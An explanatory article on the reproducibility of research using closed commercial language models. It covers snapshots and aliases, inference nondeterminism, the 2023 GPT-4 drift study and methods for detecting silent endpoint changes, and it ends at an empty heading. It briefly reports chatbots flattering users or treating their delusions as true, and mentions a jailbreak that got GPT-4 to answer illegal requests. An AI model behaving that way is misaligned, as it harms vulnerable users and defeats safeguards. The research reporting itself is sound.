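# Closed models and silent version changes: why results from commercial AI models are hard to reproduce

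## Why can a result from a closed model be impossible to reproduce?

Researchers study large language models, which are programs that generate text, and also use them as tools in medicine, psychology, software engineering and many other fields. Anyone can download some of these models, but closed models, including the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run only on computers that the provider or its partners control. Outsiders use them through a website or an API, which lets a program send prompts to the model and receive answers. If the provider changes or withdraws a closed model, nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment that used it. Leech and colleagues' 2024 catalogue of questionable practices in machine learning research lists reporting results from closed models as an irreproducible research practice.

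A researcher who sends the prompts from a published paper to a model of the same name can get a different score. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) describes one such case. Pan and colleagues had tested how well GPT-4 translates computer code and reported that 79.9% of its translations from Python into other languages worked. When Angermeir's team repeated the experiment 15 times, the best run reached 56%, and the 95% interval was 45.6% to 55.3%. For translations from the language Go, the original figure was 85.5%, and the reruns gave 50.1% to 54.5%.

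Several things could produce a gap that wide. Models answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so chance may play a part. Pan's paper named the model only as GPT-4, so the team had to pick a version (it chose gpt-4-0613), and the two experiments may have used different models. The provider may have changed the hidden instructions that precede every user's prompt, a filter that screens the answers, or the software and hardware that run the model. The team also had to assemble its own environment for running the translated programs. Finally, the original paper may contain a mistake.

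Someone with a copy of the original model can test these explanations one at a time. If the copy reproduces the old score with the original prompts and code, the paper was right and the hosted service has changed. If it doesn't, the problem is in the paper, its code or the new setup. Without the copy, the researcher can test only whether chance explains the difference, by running the prompts many times. Chance is a poor explanation here, since none of the 15 runs came near 79.9%, but any of the other explanations could still be right.

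### Reproduction, replication and the names of models

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, distinguishes reproduction, in which an independent group obtains the same result using the original authors' materials, from replication, in which the group uses materials it developed independently. Angermeir and colleagues point out that rerunning a study on a commercial model fits neither definition well, because the model may have changed in the meantime. A reproduction requires the same model as well as the same prompts and code. A replication doesn't require the same model, so a broad finding about language models can still be replicated after any one of them becomes unavailable.

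Reproduction is possible with an open-weight model because anyone with the hardware can download its weights, the numbers set during training, then store the model and run it. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the provider's website or API. Providers usually offer a closed model in snapshots, dated versions such as gpt-4-0613 that they say they will not alter. They may also offer an alias, a name such as gpt-4 that they can point at a newer snapshot.

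Missing code and data also prevent reproduction. Of the 85 software engineering papers that Angermeir's team examined, 35 came without code or data and another 15 had materials too incomplete to recover. Using an open-weight model would not have made any of these papers reproducible. But authors can still publish missing code years later, while they cannot publish a model that someone else owns.

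### Chance, and why a temperature of zero does not remove it

Nondeterminism means that an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. Much of this variation is deliberate. At each step, the model gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$. The software converts the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature, and draws a token at random according to them. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. As the temperature approaches zero, the top-scoring token's probability approaches 1, and at zero the software just picks that token.

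A temperature of zero should therefore give the same answer every time, and many researchers rely on this, but in practice the answer often varies. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions matters: $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces the variation to batching. A server handles requests from many users together, and its software chooses an order of addition that suits the size of the batch, so how busy the server is affects the last digits of each user's scores. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digits can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. For the ordinary running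 of language models, Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that the parallel parts of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, since repeating the same multiplication on the same chip gives identical results.

The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The lab then switched to a version of the software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This version was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to do a job that had taken 26.

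Users of a closed model cannot make that replacement. Some APIs let them fix the seed, the number that starts the random draw, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that a seed controls the sampling and does not affect the numerical differences on the server. Some models no longer let users set the temperature. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature and returns no log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens.

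How much this variation matters depends on the measurement. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several chips, batch sizes and models. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. It was similar in size across models, so differences between their benchmark scores more likely come from the models themselves. But a single metric can still vary widely between runs. Angermeir's team did 30 reruns of a test in which GPT-3.5 looked for security flaws. In one configuration, accuracy stayed between 50% and about 54%, while precision (the share of reported flaws that were real) ranged from 50% to 82%. A single run of that test would be a poor measure of precision, whether the model was open-weight or closed.

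### Changes behind an unchanged name

Researchers can measure random variation by repeating a run, but repetition cannot undo a change in the service. The simplest such change is a new snapshot behind an alias. OpenAI pointed its alias chat-latest at a new model four times between June and November 2026. It announced each switch, but if a paper names only the alias, readers have to work out which model produced the results. A name may also not show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, though the two names have the same form.

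A snapshot keeps a model's weights fixed, but not all the software around them. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model ID stay the same, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and that these updates occasionally alter behaviour. The surrounding software can also have bugs. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and advised customers whose work involved images to rerun their evaluations. Both models kept their names, but anyone who had tested them on images in the days between release and repair had used a version that is no longer available.

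OpenAI announced that repair. A silent change is one that the provider does not announce and that does not show in the model's name. In August and early September 2025, Claude users began to complain of worse answers, and Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) records the investigation that followed. InfoQ (2025) reports that the cause was three separate infrastructure bugs, on a service that runs across three hardware platforms. A researcher collecting data in those weeks could not have known about the bugs at the time. Differences over time in how a service answers the same prompts, announced or not, are called drift. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) found substantial drift in GPT models' scores on materials science tasks over 18 months. Statistical tests can sometimes detect drift from outside, but detecting a change does not by itself identify the cause.

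### Three problems for inference

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, argue that these difficulties limit what scientists can conclude. They call the first the versioning problem. A claim about a model assumes that its past outputs are evidence about its future ones. That assumption fails if the provider changes the model, as happened between the versions of ChatGPT that a 2023 study compared, and it fails permanently once the provider shuts the model down. A provider could ease the problem by letting users name an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period and giving credible assurances of both. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that did all this. Anthropic's fixed model IDs now let users name an exact version, at least for the weights, but each ID will eventually be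 retired.

Even if a commercial AI product never changed, researchers could not tell which part of it was responsible for a result. A website or an API often gives access to a whole system, with one or more language models, a hidden system prompt, filters, web search and perhaps a calculator. If such a system does well at arithmetic, the calculator may be the reason. Hidden system prompts are especially awkward because small differences in wording can change a model's answers a good deal. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) raises the same worry about simulations of social behaviour, where an unannounced edit to a system prompt could alter how the simulated people act between runs. Researchers can still measure how well a product performs, but they cannot say why it beats another.

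Closed models also restrict the information available to researchers, because they return text and many questions need more than text. The most reliable way to find out whether a model has learned grammar is to compare the probability it gives to a grammatical sentence with the probability it gives to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Asking the model which sentence is correct instead tests its skill at answering questions about language. Similarly, a doctor would want to know how confident a model is in a diagnosis, but the confidence it states in words may not match the probability it computed. Some APIs return probabilities for the tokens they generate, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both from the early 2020s, that gives the probability of a token the researcher chooses.

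They set out the consequences by research goal:

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof (showing that a system can do something) | Yes | Yes |
| Generating solutions that others can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating a model | Only in principle; needs a remedy for versioning | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only in principle; needs remedies for versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
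| Explaining a model from its behaviour | Only in principle; needs remedies for all three problems | Yes |
| Explaining a model from its internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

Unlike the rest, the results in the top two rows do not depend on the model's later behavior. If a closed model produces a mathematical proof, mathematicians can still check the proof after the model is withdrawn. An existence proof is a little weaker because readers who cannot rerun the model must trust the record of what it did, but later changes to the model do not make that record false. In contrast, readers use a claim like "Model M solves 80% of these problems" to predict how M will perform for them, and the claim is no longer useful for this once the name M refers to a different system or to none.

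Even with an open-weight model, researchers who want their results to be reproducible need to record their hardware and software and keep a copy of the model, because the developer can update or remove the download. If the training data are secret, nobody can rule out that the model saw the test questions in training.

### Do researchers have a choice?

Michaelov and colleagues argue that a reported lead in performance is not by itself a good reason to choose a closed model. Many would say that only closed models perform well enough, but that claim is itself a comparison between models and needs evidence that closed models don't provide. This is a fair warning about rankings, though doubt about the size of a lead does not show that the lead is absent. By their own table, a single verified success is enough to establish that a closed system can do what no open-weight model has yet done. Their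 objection also applies to comparisons that support using open-weight models. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which open-weight models were competitive with proprietary ones at summarising medical evidence, making clinical decisions and extracting findings from radiology reports, and these comparisons age in the same way. It is better for researchers to try an open-weight model on the task at hand and see whether it is good enough, which requires no ranking.

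Closed models are harder to avoid in research on social effects. Someone who wants to know how chatbots influence people's opinions, or what harm they do, should study the chatbots people use, and hundreds of millions of people use closed ones. Michaelov and colleagues largely agree, but they ask researchers to justify the choice explicitly, and they regard the findings as existence proofs with limited generality. Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*, adds that proprietary products do not represent AI as a whole. A study of agreeableness in GPT-5.2 alone, for example, would miss the variety among other models. That is true, but it doesn't help someone whose question is about GPT-5.2. The exception that Michaelov and colleagues make covers a finding that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but a finding that it does so in, say, 5% of conversations is an evaluation, and holds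 only for the version and the weeks in which the researcher measured it. Like an old opinion poll, such a figure can still be useful if it is dated.

### How common closed models are

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million full-text articles and found 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 that used language models in the research itself. Among papers that used a single model family, the share using OpenAI's GPT fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. Gemini and Claude made up another 10.2% in 2026, and open-weight families had reached 44.0%. Of the papers that used several families, 64.6% included GPT and 87.2% included at least one open-weight family, so most used both closed and open-weight models.

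Some fields rely much more on closed models. Wolfrath and colleagues counted 8,931 mentions of specific models in biomedical abstracts from 2022 to early 2026, and 77.7% were of commercial closed models. That count pools several years, so the share for 2026 alone might be lower. Angermeir's team examined 85 software engineering papers from two 2024 conferences, and 69 of them used OpenAI's models. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) found that problems with versions and access had become more common in that field's papers since 2023, even as more of the published code ran.

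Dunivin doubts that the rise of open-weight models means scientists have accepted the case for reproducibility. Among papers that used a single model family in 2026, half of the open-weight choices were Qwen, a Chinese family, while the American Llama and the French Mistral lost share. Researchers at Chinese institutions were much more likely than others to choose Chinese open-weight models, but barely more likely to choose open-weight models from elsewhere. If openness were the attraction, one would expect them to favor both.

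## Did ChatGPT get worse between March and June 2023?

In early summer 2023, many regular users of ChatGPT were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had got worse. Some suspected that OpenAI had degraded it to save money, but the company denied this. In July, three computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley published results that seemed to prove the users right. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had dropped from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months. Confino (2023) covered the result in *Fortune* under a headline that rounded the figures to 98% and 2%.

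Every number in that test was prime, though, and the researchers later revised it. Their evidence shows that two versions of GPT-4 answered the same prompts very differently, but not that the model had become less able. That difference is enough to stop an experiment from giving the same result twice.

### Two snapshots, eight tasks

Chen and colleagues tested the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. At the time, OpenAI's API offered all four. They left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to 0.1 to keep random variation low. One of the eight tasks was to count happy numbers. A number is happy if you eventually reach 1 by repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits (7 becomes 49, then 97, 130, 10 and 1). Another task used multi-hop questions, which require facts from more than one source.

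| Task (number of questions) | Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or not (1,000) | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting happy numbers (500) | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Answered | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Opinion survey (1,506) | Answered | 97.6% | 22.1% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
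| Multi-hop questions (7,405) | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% | 22.8% | 14.0% |
| Programming problems (50) | Code runs as written and passes tests | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| US medical licensing exam (340) | Correct | 86.6% | 82.1% | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| Visual puzzles (467) | Exact match | 24.6% | 27.2% | 10.9% | 14.3% |

These figures come from the October 2023 revision of the paper, which is slightly inconsistent about some of them. For instance, GPT-4's June response rate on the opinion survey is 22.1% in the text and 23.4% in a chart.

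GPT-4's scores fell on six of the eight measures and rose on two, while GPT-3.5 improved at both mathematical tasks. A lower score isn't always a worse result. The sensitive questions included a request for illegal ways to make money, and OpenAI presumably wanted GPT-4 to answer fewer of those. When the team put the same questions inside a popular jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round a model's restrictions, the March version of GPT-4 answered 78% of them and the June version 31%. Zou told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was "very difficult to say" whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

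The team used the opinion survey to check how much of the change could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 answered nearly every question in both versions, but 27% of its opinions changed between March and June. When the team ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers differed between runs, as did 7.0% of the June version's, so most of the 27% came from the update. Few studies of drift include such a check. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes this one as the closest published counterpart to its own test for false alarms.

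A stable overall score can also hide many changed answers. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.5 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-3.5's accuracy stayed about level while 27.9% of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. After such an update, a study's overall score might still be reproducible, but an analysis of particular answers would not be.

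### Why the prime-number score collapsed

The 500 primes in the first version came from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), a study of how models justify wrong answers. Zhang's team used only primes because a model that wrongly labels 9,677 as not prime has to make up factors for it, and the team wanted to examine those false factors. The same list cannot measure whether a model can tell primes from composites (products of smaller whole numbers), because a program that always answers "yes" scores 100%.

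Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, also tested the four snapshots on 500 composite numbers. They found that March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", whatever the number, and June GPT-4 almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. In their view, all four snapshots were guessing, and the update had only changed the usual guess.

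For the revised paper, Chen and colleagues used 500 primes and 500 composites. If a model labels a share $a_P$ of the primes correctly and a share $a_C$ of the composites, its accuracy on this set is

$$\frac{500\,a_P + 500\,a_C}{1000} = \frac{a_P + a_C}{2}.$$

Suppose a model ignores the number and answers "composite" a fraction $q$ of the time. It labels a share $q$ of the composites and $1-q$ of the primes correctly, so its accuracy is $\frac{(1-q)+q}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$, whatever $q$ is. On the primes alone it would score $1-q$, which could be anything from 0 to 100%.

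The revised paper's breakdown of the answers gives these counts:

| Snapshot | Primes correct (of 500) | Composites correct (of 500) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 488 | 352 | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 12 | 499 | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 74 | 422 | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 434 | 328 | 76.2% |

June GPT-4 behaved almost exactly like the guessing model, with $q$ close to 1. The column for primes still contains the original headline figures of 97.6% (488 out of 500) and 2.4% (12 out of 500).

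The results for March GPT-4 are harder to reconcile. It recognised 70% of the composites here, but Narayanan and Kapoor found that it classified almost every number as prime. The most likely reason is that the two teams chose different composites. Chen and colleagues sampled from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, 56% of which are even. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that a model could not succeed by, say, looking at the last digit. Only about 5% of the composites in the range meet these criteria.

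A program that checks only the last digit would do well on the easier set. If it called numbers ending in 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 or 8 composite and all others prime, it would correctly label every prime in this range and about 67% of the composites. Its accuracy would be about 84%, the same as March GPT-4's. GPT-4 didn't necessarily use such a rule, but a score of 84% requires very little arithmetic. The same program would get every answer wrong on Narayanan and Kapoor's composites.

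Both teams also looked at how the models reached their answers. The prompt asked the models to think step by step, a standard technique called chain of thought. March GPT-4 did so, and its answers averaged 638 characters. June GPT-4's answers averaged 3.9 characters, about the length of "[No]". Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same change, but they doubted that the March version's steps were real calculations. When asked whether 19,997 was prime, it listed the primes it needed to try and then said that none of them divided the number, without doing any of the divisions.

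Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers and judged the logic mostly sound, with some slips in arithmetic. One answer they print gives 4,323 divided by 3 as 1,441 with a remainder, but it divides exactly. Their comparison of prompts is better evidence that writing out the steps helped. March GPT-4 scored 84.0% when asked for steps and 59.6% when not. June GPT-4 scored 51% either way. The two teams' findings are compatible if March GPT-4 could identify easy composites when it wrote out its steps and answered "prime" for the rest.

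The happy-number task has a similar weakness. For each question, the model had to count the happy numbers in a short interval, and June GPT-4 usually answered that there was one. Its 35.2% score therefore depends heavily on how many of the intervals contained exactly one.

### Formatting marks around the code

For the programming task, Chen and colleagues took 50 recent "easy" problems from LeetCode, a website that tests programs automatically. They asked for code only and submitted each answer unchanged. The June version of GPT-4 tended to put its program between formatting marks, which make a chat window display the text as code but prevent the program from running if they are left in. In the first version of the paper, the team did not check whether the code between the marks was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the newer model was losing points for formatting that was meant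 to be helpful.

The revised paper includes that check. With the extra text removed, June GPT-4 solved 70% of the 50 problems. The March version stayed at 52% because it had followed the instruction and had no extra text to remove. The gap is only nine problems, which is weak evidence that GPT-4 had become better at programming, but it could clearly still program. Chen and colleagues reply that ignoring the instruction is still a problem, which is true for anyone whose software runs the code automatically.

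Formatting also explains at least part of GPT-4's largest gain, which was on multi-hop questions, where its rate of matching the correct answer rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. The team ran these questions through LangChain, a popular framework for building software on language models, which requires each reply to be in a fixed form. One question asked whether two politicians were Democrats or Republicans. March GPT-4 worked out that both were Democrats but put the answer in the wrong form, so LangChain returned an error message.

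Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions in general, and that this caused many of the falls in its scores. When they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, but June GPT-4 did use the brackets. It capitalised the word inside them, which the team counted as a failure. Compliance with a request not to apologise fell from 74% to 19%, which is harder to explain away. In the LangChain example, however, the March version broke the format. The two versions seem to have answered in different styles, and a score rose or fell depending on which style suited the program that marked the answers.

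### Capability, behaviour and reproduction

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, what it can do, from its behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. Models acquire their capabilities mainly in pre-training, which takes months for the largest ones and which developers do not repeat for an existing model. Developers then shape the behaviour by fine-tuning, a much cheaper round of training that they can repeat regularly. Fine-tuning can bring out or suppress a capability. Updates are therefore likely to change a model's behaviour a good deal while leaving its capabilities roughly the same, and Narayanan and Kapoor found nothing in the study that contradicts this.

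The evidence for unchanged capability is stronger for some tasks than for others. Removing a few formatting marks from the generated code showed that the model could still program. But June GPT-4 scored 51% on the prime-number questions whether or not the prompt asked it to work step by step. Perhaps another prompt would have restored the old score, or perhaps the model never had much skill at identifying primes, as Kapoor suggested to Scientific American.

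The distinction between capability and behaviour makes little difference for reproduction, because someone who reruns an experiment uses the original prompts and scoring, which measure behaviour. Suppose a team tested GPT-4 on the LeetCode problems in April 2023 and published a score of 52%. A second team that repeated the test on the June version would get 10%, or 70% if it noticed the formatting marks and removed them. Neither score matches the published one, although GPT-4 could program throughout. A social scientist who gave GPT-4 the opinion survey would have received answers to about 1,470 of the 1,506 questions from the March version and about 330 from the June version, which responded to many of the others by saying it had no personal opinions.

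Differences between the March and June snapshots may explain why Angermeir's team could not reproduce the code-translation study. The team reran it on the June snapshot, and the original study may have used the March one.

Researchers can sometimes adapt when a model changes. Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Scientific American that people learn how to prompt a model and have to write their prompts differently when it changes. But an experiment with a new prompt is a different experiment. If it gives the old result, readers can't be sure whether the finding was robust or the researcher kept adjusting the prompt until the results matched.

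### What OpenAI had announced

OpenAI told developers publicly when its models would change, although Chen and colleagues write that it was opaque when and how the company updated them. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced the new versions on 13 June and said that the aliases gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo would switch to them on 27 June. Developers could stay on the March versions by using their dated names. Researchers who used the alias gpt-4 in the second half of June may have collected data from both versions without noticing. In a 20 July addition to the announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that performance might be worse on some tasks, although most of its metrics had improved, and promised not to make changes that affect the outputs of a dated snapshot.

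The study did not test that promise, because it compared snapshots with different names. It is evidence of how much an announced update can alter results, but not that OpenAI silently changed a fixed snapshot. Evidence of a silent change would require repeated tests of one snapshot over time. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a suspected change to a dated version of GPT-4o based on such tests. The eight tasks also do not indicate how large a typical update's effect is, because Chen and colleagues set out to demonstrate that large drift exists on simple tasks. They mention an earlier project, ChatLog, that had found mostly shifts of less than 5% on common benchmarks.

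OpenAI gave much less information about what had changed in its models than about when they had changed. It advertised better function calling, which lets a model pass structured requests to other software, and models that were easier to steer. It did not warn developers that GPT-4 would stop showing its steps on some mathematical questions or decline to answer most of an opinion survey. The software developer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had got worse and thought users were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. But Willison (2023) also suggested that the lack of release notes "may be the biggest story here".

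## How can outsiders tell that a model has changed?

The simplest way to look for an unannounced change is to repeat an old test and compare the results. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest endpoint in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a study of how chatbots respond to users who are drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories. The language model Kimi K2 played the user for 20 turns. Graders scored each reply for negative behaviours, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for positive ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. In mid-August 2025, the GPT-5 endpoint showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. In early October, with the same 14 opening prompts, positive behaviour outweighed negative by a similar factor. The GPT-4o endpoint scored about the same in both months.

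The August figures come from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, and the October figures from the team's own run, so a difference in procedure might explain the reversal. GPT-5 graded both runs, and an AI grader can be wrong. But either problem would probably have moved GPT-4o's scores too, so GPT-4o serves as a control. With only fourteen conversations, a few odd ones can shift the average, but they could hardly turn a ratio of ten to one into one to ten.

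The bigger reservation is that gpt-5-chat-latest is an alias. OpenAI's documentation describes it as pointing to whatever snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so OpenAI intends the model behind the name to change. Kirgis and colleagues write that the version stayed the same between the two tests, but their evidence shows only that the name did. Their results show how far a finding about an alias can shift in two months.

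Frequent retesting also gets expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DailyBench, a project that ran benchmark questions on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. And a benchmark score can stay level while many of the answers behind it change, as happened with GPT-3.5 on the medical exam in 2023. Several teams have therefore looked for cheaper, more sensitive tests.

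### Comparing two sets of answers

A model's answers are partly random, so a few different answers don't prove that the model has changed. Outsiders have to judge whether an endpoint's answers on two dates come from the same probability distribution, which statisticians call a two-sample problem. A two-sample test measures how far apart the two sets of answers are, then checks whether two sets from a single distribution would often be that far apart by chance.

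Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this idea to passages of text. They line up two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token or character. Call this count $k(y, y')$. They average it over pairs of answers from the first set, over pairs from the second set, and over pairs with one answer from each:

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y'_P)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y'_Q)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)].$$

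If $P = Q$, all three averages are equal and the result, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is zero. If the model has changed, its new answers usually resemble each other more than they resemble the old ones, and the discrepancy is positive. The team tried this on models altered by quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, or by watermarking, which hides a statistical signature in the text. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the alteration, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

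For an open-weight model, the first set of answers can come from the downloaded weights. In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues checked 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models this way, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven of them gave answers with a different distribution from Meta's weights. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers, whose endpoints all passed. The team discloses this.)

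Auditors of a closed model do not have access to its weights, so they can only compare its current answers with answers that someone collected from the same endpoint before the change.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Chauvin and colleagues get by with far less text, because they use logprobs. A sampled token shows only which token the software drew, but some APIs will also return the logprobs of the 5 to 20 likeliest candidates. The method, logprob tracking, works like this:

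1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" and request a single token of output, with logprobs.
2. Repeat the request, ten times in the team's experiments, because numerical noise on the server makes the logprobs fluctuate even when nothing has changed.
3. Average each token's logprob over the repeats. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest logprob in that list.
4. Do all this again at a later date, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
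5. Run a permutation test to find out whether chance could explain the difference.

If $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are token $i$'s average logprobs on the two dates, and $n$ is the number of different tokens in all the replies, the mean absolute difference is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

For the permutation test, the auditor pools the replies from both dates, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates $S$. After many such shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles that gave an $S$ at least as large as the real one. If nothing has changed, the dates are arbitrary labels, so the real $S$ should look like the shuffled ones.

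Here is an invented example with two tokens and three requests on each day:

| Token | Monday's logprobs | Average | Friday's logprobs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.48, −0.50, −0.52 | −0.50 | −0.58, −0.60, −0.62 | −0.60 |
| "I" | −1.18, −1.20, −1.22 | −1.20 | −0.98, −1.00, −1.02 | −1.00 |

The averages differ by 0.10 and 0.20, so $S = 0.15$. There are 20 ways to divide six replies into two groups of three, and only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give an $S$ that large, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. That is above the usual 5% limit, and with three replies per group it can never be lower. With ten per group there are 184,756 divisions, and the p-value can fall to about 0.00001.

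Even a prompt like "x" works because fine-tuning or quantization usually alters all of a model's weights, which shifts its probabilities even on unrelated text. To compare the method's accuracy with that of two others, the team altered each of five small open-weight models in 58 ways. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a changed model gives a larger test statistic than an unchanged one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Logprob tracking scored 0.915, comparing results on 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and Model Equality Testing scored 0.670.

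The error margins of the top two methods overlap, so logprob tracking's clearest advantage is its price. At GPT-4.1's rates, a year of hourly sampling costs $0.14 per endpoint with logprob tracking, $146 with Model Equality Testing and $332 with the algebra questions. Logprob tracking was also much better at detecting very small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions were reliable only when one in 16 weights was deleted, and Model Equality Testing only when half were. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

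### Open-weight models change too

At that price, the team could monitor 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of those changes, 34 affected open-weight models, and none was on the 19 endpoints that OpenAI itself ran.

Endpoints were observed for different lengths of time, so rates are more informative than counts. OpenAI and xAI, which served their own closed models, had one suspected change in 9.7 endpoint-years, on Grok 4. Seven companies that served open-weight models had 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years, about ten times the rate. The remaining two suspected changes were at Microsoft's Azure, and at least one affected GPT-4o, so a closed model can change at one provider but not at another.

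At the average rate for all providers, OpenAI would have had about six changes, so luck is unlikely to explain why the team detected none. But the team used a much less sensitive rule in the field than in the laboratory, flagging a change only if $S$ exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1.0 means that token probabilities moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so smaller changes would not have counted. The OpenAI endpoints also included dated snapshots such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which OpenAI has promised not to alter. The result supports that promise, at least for large changes, but it isn't evidence about aliases.

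An open-weight model stays fixed when a researcher downloads and runs a copy, but on somebody else's server it can change just as a closed model can. A paper that used Llama through a hosting company may therefore be as hard to repeat as one that used GPT-4o. Readers of the Llama paper can at least download the weights and try the experiment on those, though the score may not match if the host was serving an altered version at the time.

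None of the 37 changes comes with an explanation, and new weights, different chips or an edited system prompt can all change $S$. In one case the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. The team asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

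$S$ also doesn't indicate how much a change matters for a given experiment. A model whose reply to "x" has shifted might score the same on a medical benchmark or far worse. Gao and colleagues compared their own measure of distance with differences in accuracy on a programming benchmark and found only a moderate correlation ($R^2 = 0.39$). In several cases the text differed a lot but the accuracy hardly differed, often because both versions failed in different ways.

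The method doesn't work on an endpoint that returns no logprobs. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned them. In a March 2025 survey, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) listed OpenAI as returning up to 20 per token and Anthropic as returning none. Access has narrowed since then, as GPT-6 Astra also returns none.

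### Detecting changes from text alone

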